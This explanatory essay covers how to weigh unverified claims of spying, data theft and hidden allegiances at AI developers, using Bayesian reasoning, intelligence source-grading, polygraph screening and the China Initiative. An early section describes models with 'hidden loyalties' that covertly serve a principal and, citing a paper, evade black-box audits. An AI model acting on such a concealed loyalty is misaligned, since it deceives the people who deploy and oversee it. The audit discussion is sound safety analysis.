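# Assessing unverified reports of spying, data theft, covert misuse and hidden loyalties at AI developers

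## What an unverified report is and how its strength is judged

AI developers hold source code, research plans, customers' conversations and model weights (the numbers that training produces and that together make up a model), all of which outsiders want. They employ people who can access all of this, and they sell models that other companies and governments depend on. Sometimes someone alleges that one of these people or models secretly serves someone else, or that something valuable has already been stolen. The company usually can't confirm the claim at first, and neither can the regulator or police officer who hears it next.

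A report here is a claim of wrongdoing that reaches someone able to act on it. It may come from a named person, an anonymous one or a public post. It is unverified until someone confirms or refutes it, which does not indicate whether it is true. The recipient still has to decide, on the day it arrives, whether to act now, examine the claim, hold the report until more information comes in, or close it. This first decision is called triage. Any sensible choice starts from how strong the report is, though the possible harm and the speed at which evidence disappears also matter when several reports need attention at once.

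### Four kinds of claim

Covert misuse of systems means using a company's models, accounts or computers for a purpose the user conceals. Examples include an employee who removes a model's safeguards for a friend and a customer who runs an attack under a false name. Data theft means taking files, weights or recordings without permission. Reports of either are claims about acts, and acts on computers tend to leave traces such as access logs, unusual transfer volumes and copies on a laptop.

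A hidden allegiance is a person's concealed commitment to a state, a competitor or some other outside party. A claim that an employee has one is about their intentions and relationships, and it can be true even if they have so far done nothing wrong at work. Access logs will rarely settle such a claim, but evidence of payments, contacts or instructions from the outside party might.

A hidden loyalty is a model's undisclosed tendency to advance a particular party's interests. That party is called the principal, a term also used for the party behind a person with a hidden allegiance. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a technical paper, uses the term "secret loyalty" and adds to the definition that the model appears to operate normally. The paper distinguishes this from a backdoor, where a fixed trigger sets off a fixed behaviour. A model with a hidden loyalty in the broad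 sense can act on it in varied circumstances and in ways nobody specified beforehand, so an investigator may not know what behaviour to look for.

People often conflate these claims. "There are spies at the company" might mean that some employees have hidden allegiances, that files are missing, or both. Proof of a theft is only modest evidence that the thief was working for a foreign principal, since people also steal files to start a company or impress a new employer.

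### Taking a report apart

Suppose someone alleges that an engineer copied model weights for a foreign intelligence service. The allegation contains three claims: that somebody copied the weights, that this engineer did it, and that he did it for that service. Each claim has its own evidence and its own innocent explanations.

To test whether anyone copied the weights, an investigator checks storage and network records and considers whether a backup job or routine transfer would look the same. To test whether the engineer did it, the investigator has to establish who was using the account. Somebody else may have used his password, so it matters where the device was and where he was at the time. Testing the link to the intelligence service requires other evidence, such as messages, payments or travel records, which a company often has no lawful way to obtain. The term "attribution" covers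 both who did an act and for whom, but confidently identifying the person does not establish who he was working for.

Each claim added to a report usually makes the whole less probable, and the whole can never be more probable than its least probable claim. Suppose an investigator is 90% sure that someone copied the weights, 70% sure that it was the engineer if anyone did, and 30% sure that he did it for the service if he did it at all. She should put the probability of the whole story at about 19% (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3). But she already has good reason to change the access keys, because that step depends only on the 90% claim.

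A report about a model breaks down into separate claims in a similar way. The odd behaviour must recur when someone else tries it, come from the model's training rather than from hidden instructions, a faulty tool or chance, and benefit an identifiable principal. Even if all of this is true, the behaviour may not have been intended, because training data that nobody meant to skew can produce a lopsided pattern.

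### Rating the source apart from the information

Intelligence services have long used a standard system to record how far they trust a report. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) trace it to the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division in the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version. In the Admiralty system, an officer gives the source a letter from A to F, based on how often it has been right before, and separately gives the information a number from 1 to 6, based on how likely it is to be true given everything else the officer knows. A possibly true report from a usually reliable source is rated B3.

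Rating the source and the information separately is appealing because good sources pass on bad information, and people with poor records are sometimes right. An F for the source or a 6 for the information means that the officer can't judge it, which is different from a low mark. A first-time informant gets an F, however senior or sincere, and a claim gets a 6 if no other information bears on it. Many reports to AI developers probably start close to F6, because few employees have reported a spy before.

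People may not be able to use the scales as designed. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested US Army captains who were close to finishing a course for intelligence officers. Forty-nine captains attended two sessions two weeks apart, but Samet discarded the answers of 12 as incoherent, leaving 37. In one task the captains saw a single rating and estimated the probability that the reported event would happen. The table gives their average answers.

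| Source | Mean probability | Information | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 0.86 | 1: confirmed by other sources | 0.93 |
| B: usually reliable | 0.73 | 2: probably true | 0.79 |
| C: fairly reliable | 0.57 | 3: possibly true | 0.61 |
| D: not usually reliable | 0.36 | 4: doubtfully true | 0.38 |
| E: unreliable | 0.18 | 5: improbable | 0.21 |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | none asked for | 6: truth cannot be judged | none asked for |

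Individual captains' answers varied widely, though the averages look orderly. For "possibly true" they gave anything from 0.40 to 0.80, and "fairly reliable" had the same range. A writer had objected to putting "possibly true" in the middle of the scale, in an article that the CIA has since released. The captains agreed closely on how to rank the combined ratings but disagreed about what any given rating meant. A reader deciding whether to suspend somebody needs to know what a rating means as well as where it ranks.

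Most of the captains also treated the letter and the number as linked, though the Army's manual treated them as independent. Samet gave the captains one half of a rating and asked how likely each value of the other half was. Only 10 of the 37 (27%) answered as if the two were independent. The rest expected a C source to come with a 3, a D source with a 4, and so on. Samet cites a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace that found much the same pattern in an Army exercise, where 87% of ratings were A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6. B2 alone made up 74%, so the ratings gave readers very little information.

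When the letter and number conflicted, the captains usually went with the number. Samet gave each captain 100 choices between pairs of ratings such as A3 and C1, and they chose the one with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. One step down the number scale lowered their probability estimates about as much as two steps down the letter scale. They gave an improbable story from a completely reliable source (A5) an average probability of 0.38, and a confirmed story from an unreliable source (E1) an average of roughly 0.75.

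Kelly and colleagues ran a newer test with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and then with 175 members of the public. Participants saw six codes and used 100-point sliders to rate how accurate, informative, trustworthy and usable information with each code would be. The analysts rated E1 as more accurate than A5 but less trustworthy, so the ranking depended on which quality they were asked about. In most other comparisons, the letter and the number carried about equal weight, unlike in Samet's study. The public answered much as the analysts did, though only 13% of them had seen the scales before. This gives little evidence that the training helps, although participants saw the codes without the context an analyst would normally have.

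It is less clear whether conflicting codes also lead a person to answer the same question differently when asked again. A 2023 experiment by Mandel and others suggested that they do. Kelly and colleagues repeated some questions within a session, applied a different scoring rule, and found that answers were most consistent for codes that conflicted mildly. They consider the evidence inconclusive.

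Samet proposed replacing the code with a single probability that the report is true, and keeping the source's track record on file separately. This seems right for an AI developer too, though the two questions behind the code (has this source been right before, and what else do we know?) are still worth asking one at a time. The problem lies in compressing the answers into a code that others can misread.

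### From a report to a probability

Getting to a probability requires a starting point. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, is simplest in odds:

**odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio**

The odds before the report come from the base rate, which is how common the alleged thing is among comparable people, companies or models. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

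Suppose a report claims that a particular employee has a hidden allegiance, and that 1 in 1,000 comparable employees has one (a figure used purely for illustration). The odds before the report are 1 to 999. Suppose also that 40% of employees with a hidden allegiance become the subject of such a report, and so do 2% of those without one, because colleagues misread things, hold grudges or repeat gossip. The likelihood ratio is then 40/2, or 20. Multiplying the initial odds by 20 gives odds of 20 to 999, a probability of 20/1,019, or about 2%.

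This result is lower than many people expect because the thing alleged is rare. If guilt and innocence had started out equally likely, evidence 20 times likelier under guilt would be close to decisive, putting the probability of guilt at about 95%. For the same reason, anyone who screens a whole workforce with a test this strong will mostly flag innocent people.

Professional methods don't always guard against the mistake. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that US intelligence agencies favour, an analyst lists rival explanations and counts the evidence inconsistent with each. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that the technique gives no guidance on revising prior beliefs, and that its results can differ from those of Bayes' rule when some explanations start out much more likely than others. That concern applies here, because starting odds of 1 to 999 are about as unequal as an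 investigator is likely to see.

Suppose there is a second report about the same employee. If its author saw something for herself and knew nothing of the first report, her report also has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the odds to 400 to 999 and the probability to about 29%. If she only passed on the first report, she would have done so whether or not it was true, so her report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 2%.

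Most second reports fall between these cases. For example, two colleagues may have seen different incidents but discussed over lunch what they meant. The second report's likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving it *given the first report* if the claim is true, divided by the same probability if the claim is false. If their conversation lowers that ratio from 20 to 3, the two reports together give odds of 60 to 999, a probability of just under 6%. So the most useful questions for a second witness are often how she came to know and whom she had already spoken to. A single new detail that can be checked against company records may be worth more than several additional witnesses.

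Evidence can also make a claim less likely. Suppose a check would confirm a true claim nine times in ten and would never confirm a false one. If the check finds nothing, the investigator should accept that the odds have fallen tenfold and that a 2% probability is now about 0.2%.

### Curveball

US intelligence agencies failed on several of these points when they assessed Iraq's supposed biological weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to the US President, traces the error to an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. That service shared what he said but would not give the Americans direct access to him. The Defense Department's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Its officers saw their role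 as passing on information and did not try to vet him.

In October 2002 the agencies' joint estimate attributed its judgment on mobile plants to multiple sources. But the sources that analysts counted as support for Curveball had each supplied only one report on the plants. The CIA and a foreign service had already judged one of them a fabricator, but nobody had recalled his report, so analysts kept using it. Another retracted his account in 2003. The CIA declared Curveball's reporting fabricated in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion, and post-war investigators found no evidence of the mobile plants. A hundred reports from one man can show that his story is consistent, but they don't provide independent confirmation of it.

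The apparent corroboration was also weak. A CIA official argued in December 2002 that it established only that Curveball had been to the place he described, which could be true of a fabricator too. Imagery of the site showed a wall across the path that his mobile trailers supposedly took, but analysts set this aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to mislead them. If analysts count both a clear path and a blocked one in favour of a claim, the imagery is not evidence for it.

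The estimate made things worse by describing Curveball as "credible". Its drafters apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but the WMD Commission notes that an ordinary reader would have taken the word as a judgment of the man. In Admiralty terms, that reader would have mistaken a comment on the information (the number) for a rating of the source (the letter).

### How much proof each step requires

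Whether a probability of 2% or 29% is enough to act on depends on the proposed action. The standard of proof (the strength of evidence someone needs before acting) rises with the damage a mistake would do.

| Step | Who decides | What the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| Protective measure | Security team or manager | A specific, possible claim, and potential harm well above the cost of the measure |
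| Inquiry | Company, regulator or police | Concrete facts that make the claim worth testing |
| Dismissal | Employer | Depends on country and contract; a fair-minded employer wants reasonable grounds after hearing the employee's side |
| Civil judgment | Court | Usually that the claim is more likely true than not |
| Criminal conviction | Judge or jury | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

The table simplifies these standards. Police forces, including the FBI, have their own thresholds within the inquiry stage. The standard for dismissal varies most. A British employer who dismisses someone for misconduct generally has to show that it honestly believed the person was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. Most American employers can dismiss staff without proving anything, as long as the reason isn't an unlawful one such as discrimination. An American dismissal may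 therefore rest on much weaker evidence than a civil judgment, and outsiders should be slow to treat it as a finding of guilt.

A protective measure is a reversible step that limits possible harm without finding anyone at fault, such as preserving logs or narrowing access to a set of files. It can be justified even when the claim is very unlikely to be true. The measure is worth taking whenever the probability of the claim, multiplied by the loss the measure would avert if the claim were true, exceeds the burden of the measure. At 2%, the loss has to be more than 50 times the burden. The theft of model weights would easily be that large a loss compared with the burden of storing logs for a few extra months. Suspending a named engineer in front of his team might not be justified, because colleagues will draw their own conclusions and the company can't easily undo them. Tightening access for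 everyone in the same role is usually better.

Punishment requires a higher probability of guilt than an inquiry does, because its main risk is harming innocent people. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this ratio implies convicting only when the probability of guilt is above ten in eleven, or about 91%. Courts don't put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but 29% falls far short of it. That probability is more than enough to justify an inquiry, which gathers evidence that could raise or lower it.

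The steps also depend on different parts of the report. An employer can preserve logs on the mere possibility that someone copied something. To dismiss someone for breaking a data policy, it needs evidence of what was done and who did it, but not of a foreign principal. In American criminal law, economic espionage is a more serious offence than stealing trade secrets, and prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent. Prosecutors may therefore have overwhelming evidence of trade secret theft but no chance of proving economic espionage. The milder steps carry over fairly well to a model suspected of hidden loyalty. The developer can take it off sensitive work and then run a model audit, a structured examination for undisclosed behaviour. The more serious steps, such as dismissal and prosecution, can apply only to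 whoever built the loyalty in.

The form of evidence matters as well as its strength. An anonymous message may be an excellent reason to check the logs, but a criminal court will rarely accept it as proof of what it alleges, because the defence can't question its author. Investigators who want to meet a higher standard of proof have to replace the tip with records and witnesses who can appear in court.

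The accuser bears the burden of proof at every step. The WMD Commission found that analysts had reversed this burden on Iraq and had come to require evidence that the weapons did *not* exist. A company can do the same to an employee by asking him to prove that he has no hidden allegiance, then treating the absence of suspicious messages as a sign that he is good at hiding it. It can also mistake its own response to a report for evidence. If a report leads to an inquiry and a newspaper then writes about the inquiry, the company may seem to have more evidence, but it still has only one source.

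## The claim that Chinese spies work at OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026 a former AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, said on a podcast that China already had spies inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and, in a post on X, accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards an AI that can improve itself. When the host, the entrepreneur Patrick Bet-David, asked how sure he was about the spies, Coxon said 90% and called it almost certain.

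Infobae, an Argentine news site, gave the fullest account of Coxon's reasons. He said that people inside the companies talk about spies, sometimes as a joke, though he considers the matter serious. He said the companies don't run background checks on the staff building what could become a superweapon. He also attributed China's speed in AI to copying and stealing from the United States. His reported reasons don't include a missing file, a payment or a meeting with a foreign official.

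Coxon named nobody. When Bet-David brought up an Asian American executive at OpenAI, Coxon replied that he did not think the man was a spy. He objected to stereotyping Chinese nationals and said he did not want a witch-hunt.

The South China Morning Post reported the interview and other outlets relayed its story, so the reports in different languages all rest on Coxon's word alone. World Journal's Chinese-language version, *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, reports that Coxon offered no evidence and that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. Antena 3's Romanian version, *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, opens by stating that almost 40% of staff at American AI labs are Chinese. That misreads a figure later in the article from the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38% of top AI researchers working in the US come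 from China. MacroPolo counted authors at a leading conference, not employees of any company.

Infobae, World Journal and NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* carried no reply to the claim from either company or any government. American officials have spoken about the wider subject. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was discussing an arrest at OpenAI when he said that commercial and state-sponsored espionage are both "realities" for AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores* (2026), a Washington Post article in Spanish, reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wrote in court papers in March 2026 that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the Pentagon's concerns in its dispute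 with the company. Having ties to China is a much weaker allegation than spying for it.

### What Coxon was in a position to know

A pre-training researcher is a good witness to how the company vetted him, how much of his colleagues' work he could open and what people said over lunch, but he is poorly placed to know about spies. The company's security team or the FBI would hold that evidence, and both have good reason to tell as few people as possible. Coxon himself acknowledged that he is not a specialist in security procedures. On the Admiralty scale he would get an F, meaning his reliability cannot be judged, like any first-time informant.

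The jokes are weak evidence of spies. *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, describes the training OpenAI gives its employees. In one scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground, asks about work and turns out to be a spy. Trainers also warn about seduction and tell employees to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. Employees who hear these warnings would probably joke about spies whether or not there were any, so the likelihood ratio of the jokes is close to 1.

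His statement about background checks is easier to test, and it looks too strong. *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying* (Saxena) cites a 2024 Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had stepped up their vetting of staff and applicants. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the same newspaper in November 2026 that it runs what it describes as strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Coxon may have meant that nobody put him through anything like a government security clearance, which could be true even if both companies check every CV. For a clearance, investigators examine finances and foreign contacts and interview people who know the applicant.

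Coxon's claim is also somewhat ambiguous. A "spy" could be a trained intelligence officer, an engineer who sells documents, or a researcher who reluctantly answers questions from an official back home because his parents live there. A broader meaning makes the claim more likely to be true but less informative. The claim also covers two companies, so if he is 90% sure that *both* have spies, and the two are equally likely and independent, he must be about 95% sure of each.

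Even so, the claim is plausible. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already said he assumed foreign spies had obtained some sensitive information from American AI companies. He thought the most attractive targets were algorithmic secrets, which may be only a few lines of code that an insider could memorise. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets for China. Before Coxon said anything, a well-informed outsider might have put the chance of a Chinese spy at one of these companies at, say, 70%.

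Coxon's remark should change that outsider's estimate only slightly, because he would probably believe much the same if there were no spies. The weak vetting, the jokes and China's record would all look the same to him. If he is 1.2 times as likely to say it when it is true as when it is false, the outsider's estimate should rise from 70% to 74%. The claim can therefore be quite likely even though his report is very weak evidence for it. Most of Coxon's 90% comes from background beliefs that anyone could hold without having worked at either company.

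### Evidence that spying would be easy

There is much better evidence that spying from inside OpenAI would have been easy. A November 2026 Reuters investigation, also carried by NDTV, drew on five people familiar with the company's security. They said that staff had raised concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that some came to believe management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could open it could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now sift through it. Three people also said the company had not regularly checked its internal tools for security flaws.

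OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict controls, that the shared repository does not contain the model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said recent actions show that the security programme is identifying and responding to risks. One of Reuters' sources said a senior executive had moved a quarter of the production engineers to security infrastructure in August, which suggests that the company agreed with at least some of the criticism.

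Outsiders have also got into both companies' systems. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and from there reached internal systems, including the shared repository. They told OpenAI, which thanked them. In late October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said that the data accessed included some business contacts and basic user records. In 2023, an intruder took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI, though the company said he had reached only Slack channels open to all staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, had written a memo that year about what China *could* do, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and he shared it with some board members after the breach.

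Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, gave similar warnings in 2024. It had interviewed insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers in coordination with the State Department. Its founders told The Washington Times (2024) that some researchers took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work, and that people ran experiments on models without proper supervision. To protect their sources, they would not say which company did what, so no company could answer a specific charge. Google DeepMind said it took security seriously, and the State Department said that Gladstone's assessment did not necessarily represent the government's views. One founder, Edouard Harris, also said that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis", but he gave the newspaper no example of a theft.

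Weak security makes an undetected spy more plausible. It also makes the small number of arrests less reassuring, since a company that keeps poor logs will catch few people. This is partly offset because a foreign service that can get what it wants from outside has less need to recruit an employee, which is slow and risky. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI said a suspected China-based group had emailed malware to its staff and that its filters had stopped the messages. This is decent evidence that somebody in China wanted OpenAI's data, but it has little bearing on whether anyone inside the company was helping.

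People on both sides draw firm conclusions from little evidence. According to Harris, a security official at one lab had told a colleague that Chinese theft was no concern, because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. This account reached the newspaper third-hand, and thieves have good reason to hide what they took, so the absence of a similar model is poor evidence that the lab is safe. After the October arrest at OpenAI, a security consultant, Randy Watt, told the Wall Street Journal that catching one person means there are half a dozen more. He may be right, but one arrest isn't enough to estimate how many others there are. The Washington Post noted that arrests and convictions are rare compared with the number of foreign workers in American technology companies, which could mean that spies are rare or that companies seldom catch them.

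Other allegations from the same autumn were easier to investigate. On 30 September Britain's security service, MI5, named the China General Technology Research Institute as a body that funds academic research for Chinese state security, and said that more than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to its projects, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). MI5 could be wrong, but a university can search its grants for the institute's name, and the institute can respond to the allegation.

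In November, three committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to brief them on his dealings with an executive of another company, Megaspeed. Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026) describes the Megaspeed executive as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset. The chairmen did not allege wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Seek Closed-Door Briefing From Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that China has denied the espionage allegations. It also reports that Nvidia's board hired outside lawyers to investigate, though the board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised the company's secrets. The phrase "publicly reported" attributes the label to the press, so newspapers that quote the chairmen do not corroborate it. But the allegation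 concerns one person and a set of meetings, so the lawyers can check it against diaries and messages.

Coxon's claim offers no such starting point, and it is almost impossible to refute because someone would have to clear every employee. One proven case at each company would confirm it. Suppose a company held a review that had a 30% chance of catching a spy if there was one, and the review found nothing. Someone who was 90% confident beforehand that the company employed a spy should still be 86% confident. If the review had a 90% chance of catching a spy, that person should still be 47% confident.

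### What a 90% chance implies about one employee

Suppose Coxon's 90% is exactly right for an imaginary company with 5,000 employees. If each employee independently has the same probability *p* of being a spy, the probability that nobody is a spy is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 5,000 times. That has to equal 10%, so:

***p* = 1 − 0.1^(1/5,000) ≈ 0.00046**

This is about 1 in 2,170, which implies an average of about 2.3 spies in the company. Someone who accepts Coxon's figure should still be more than 99.9% sure that any given colleague is not a spy.

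The result hardly depends on how confident Coxon is. If he were 50% sure, the chance that a given employee is a spy would be about 1 in 7,200, and if he were 99% sure, about 1 in 1,090. The assumption of independence matters more, because one spy might recruit another. Without it, a 90% chance of *at least one* spy is compatible with an average of as few as 0.9 spies, or about 1 in 5,600 employees.

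The figure of 1 in 2,170 is the base rate to use if a report about a particular person arrives later. With the likelihood ratio of 20 from the earlier illustration, Bayes' rule raises that probability to about 0.9%.

Nationality is weaker evidence that someone is a spy than people tend to assume. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 employees are Chinese nationals and China recruits only from that group. The rate among them is then about 1 in 435, five times the company average, and more than 99.7% of them are innocent. Five is the highest possible factor here because the group makes up a fifth of the workforce. If its share were 38%, as in MacroPolo's figures for top researchers, the maximum would be 2.6. The real factor is lower, since China also recruits people with no family connection to the country. In 2018, for example, a jury convicted Kevin Mallory, an American who had worked for the CIA,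 of conspiring to pass defence secrets to Chinese intelligence.

These figures help in assessing Triolo's criticism. Coxon disavowed stereotyping, and the public has an interest in knowing how well AI companies guard their work. But listeners who are told "there are spies" can only wonder who they are, and nationality is the only clue the claim gives them. Bet-David raised an Asian American executive's name with Coxon in the same conversation.

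### Testing everyone

A company might hope to find its 2.3 spies by screening the whole workforce. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examines the consequences of such screening. The US National Research Council produced the study for the Department of Energy, which was using polygraphs on staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The study gives the example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen spy looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen innocent person, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

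An index of 0.90 is generous. The median in laboratory studies was 0.86, and those studies asked about a specific incident, such as a mock theft. The committee thought accuracy was almost certainly lower in general screening.

The examiner can choose how deceptive someone must look to fail. The committee gave results for two of these thresholds, and the last two columns are calculated from its counts.

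| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that a person who fails is a spy | Likelihood ratio of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8 in 1,606 (0.5%) | 5 |
| Set to spare innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 | 2 in 41 (4.9%) | 51 |

With the first threshold, 16% of innocent employees fail, and about 200 people come under suspicion for every spy among them. With the second, only 39 innocent employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. Passing at the second threshold also provides almost no reassurance, because 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or 1 in 1,245, compared with 1 in 1,000 before anyone took the test. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it to screen employees.

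Supporters of screening reply that a failed test need only lead to further inquiry, and that the prospect of a test may deter spies or prompt confessions. The committee accepted that polygraphs can have these effects, though they depend on people believing in the test and don't make its results more accurate. Further inquiry is a reasonable response when it costs little and can be kept private. Neither is true when 1,606 people have to be investigated, and if investigators have no better test than the polygraph, they will end up either clearing nearly everyone or keeping hundreds of innocent people under suspicion.

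In the imaginary AI company, the first threshold would flag about 800 innocent people and, on average, 1.8 of the 2.3 spies. The second would flag about 20 innocent people and, on average, 0.5 of the spies. US law has barred most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs since 1988, but the same arithmetic applies to newer methods. Saxena describes software from Strider Technologies that uses data on foreign recruitment methods, such as Chinese "talent plans" with high pay, to flag people for more screening. A company considering such a tool should ask the seller what share of known spies it flags and what share of ordinary employees. Without both numbers, the company can't tell how much a flag raises the chance that someone is a spy.

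### The China Initiative

The US government has already tried a search for spies focused on one country. From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit.

The government had serious reasons for it. The department said about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of trade secret cases had some link to China. These shares partly reflect where investigators had looked. In 2020 FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case related to China about every ten hours. Some of the cases were strong. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aircraft engine technology, and a judge later sentenced him to 20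 years. Officials also argued that grant applicants of any background owe agencies honest answers about foreign money. A month after Xu's conviction, a jury found Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese heritage, guilty of lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme.

Critics replied that the programme had shifted from prosecuting spies to prosecuting paperwork violations. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review built a database of 77 cases that it could link to the initiative, with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by then, but this figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because many cases were still open and some defendants were in China, where American courts could not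 reach them. The academic cases are better evidence for the critics' claim, since many concerned undisclosed affiliations and several collapsed.

Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of concealing Chinese affiliations when he applied for an Energy Department grant and of failing to declare a foreign bank account. He pleaded not guilty. A year later the prosecutors dropped every charge and said they could no longer meet their burden of proof. Energy Department officials had told them that the application had not required Chen to list those affiliations and the department would have funded him even if he had.

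In February 2020, prosecutors charged Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, with defrauding NASA by hiding a post at a university in Beijing. According to press accounts of the trial, an FBI agent admitted that he had wrongly told Hu's university that Hu was linked to the Chinese military. Agents had watched Hu and his son for well over a year without finding espionage. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on all counts, ruling that no rational jury could find that he had meant to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The University of Tennessee had dismissed Hu before the acquittal but later gave him his job back.

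Neither man was charged with spying. Spies are very rare, so investigators who search a large group for them will mostly find none. But if they look hard enough at any academic with an international career, they will often find an incomplete form. If the academic's ties to China have already made them suspicious, the omission starts to look like concealment.

Nobody outside the government can calculate the programme's false positive rate, because the collapsed cases don't show how many people the FBI investigated and quietly cleared. For a rough comparison from earlier years, the lawyer Andrew Kim published a study in 2018 of prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act up to 2015. He found that about one in five defendants of Asian heritage were never proven guilty of a serious offence, roughly double the rate for other defendants. This is what one would expect if prosecutors had charged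 Asian defendants on weaker evidence, though the sample was small and Kim inferred heritage from names.

The programme also harmed people who were never charged. Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent in the US for a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Some 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people were probably more willing to answer, so the true shares may be lower, but if even half as many left, that would work against the programme's aim of protecting American research.

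Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department official who ended the initiative, said he believed its prosecutors had acted on genuine national security concerns. He also said that grouping cases under one country's name had fed a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China. The department said it would keep prosecuting Chinese espionage under a strategy that also covers other countries.

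### Measures the claim can and can't justify

Even if the probability that Coxon's claim is true were a small fraction of his 90%, it would support protective measures that work without anyone knowing who the spy is. A company can limit each project's code to the people who work on it, require two people to approve any copying of model weights, and keep logs of large downloads. Constantin reports that OpenAI has put private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, and that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. These measures slow work and reduce openness. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". But the measures would also stop a thief who isn't working for a foreign power, an outside hacker using a stolen password, or a spy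 for some other country, and the Reuters findings justified most of them independently of Coxon's claim.

Stronger vetting is reasonable if it is based on the job and applies to everyone who does that job. The companies have better evidence of a hiring risk than a podcast. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a filing that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them. The filing doesn't establish that any were Chinese or that any were hired, but it is a good reason to verify every applicant's identity. Checks at hiring still miss people who become a threat later, as Aviv Nahum, whose company sells tools for detecting insider risk, pointed out to the Wall Street Journal.

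The claim can't justify investigating, suspending or dismissing any particular person, because it doesn't raise the probability that any one person is a spy much above 1 in 2,170. It also can't justify excluding Chinese nationals. NDTV says Coxon advocates mandatory background checks and potentially restrictive hiring rules like those in aerospace. In Infobae's account, he is more tentative and gives no specific mechanism. He predicts, rather than advocates, a ban on Chinese citizens, which he would find a little sad because they are his friends.

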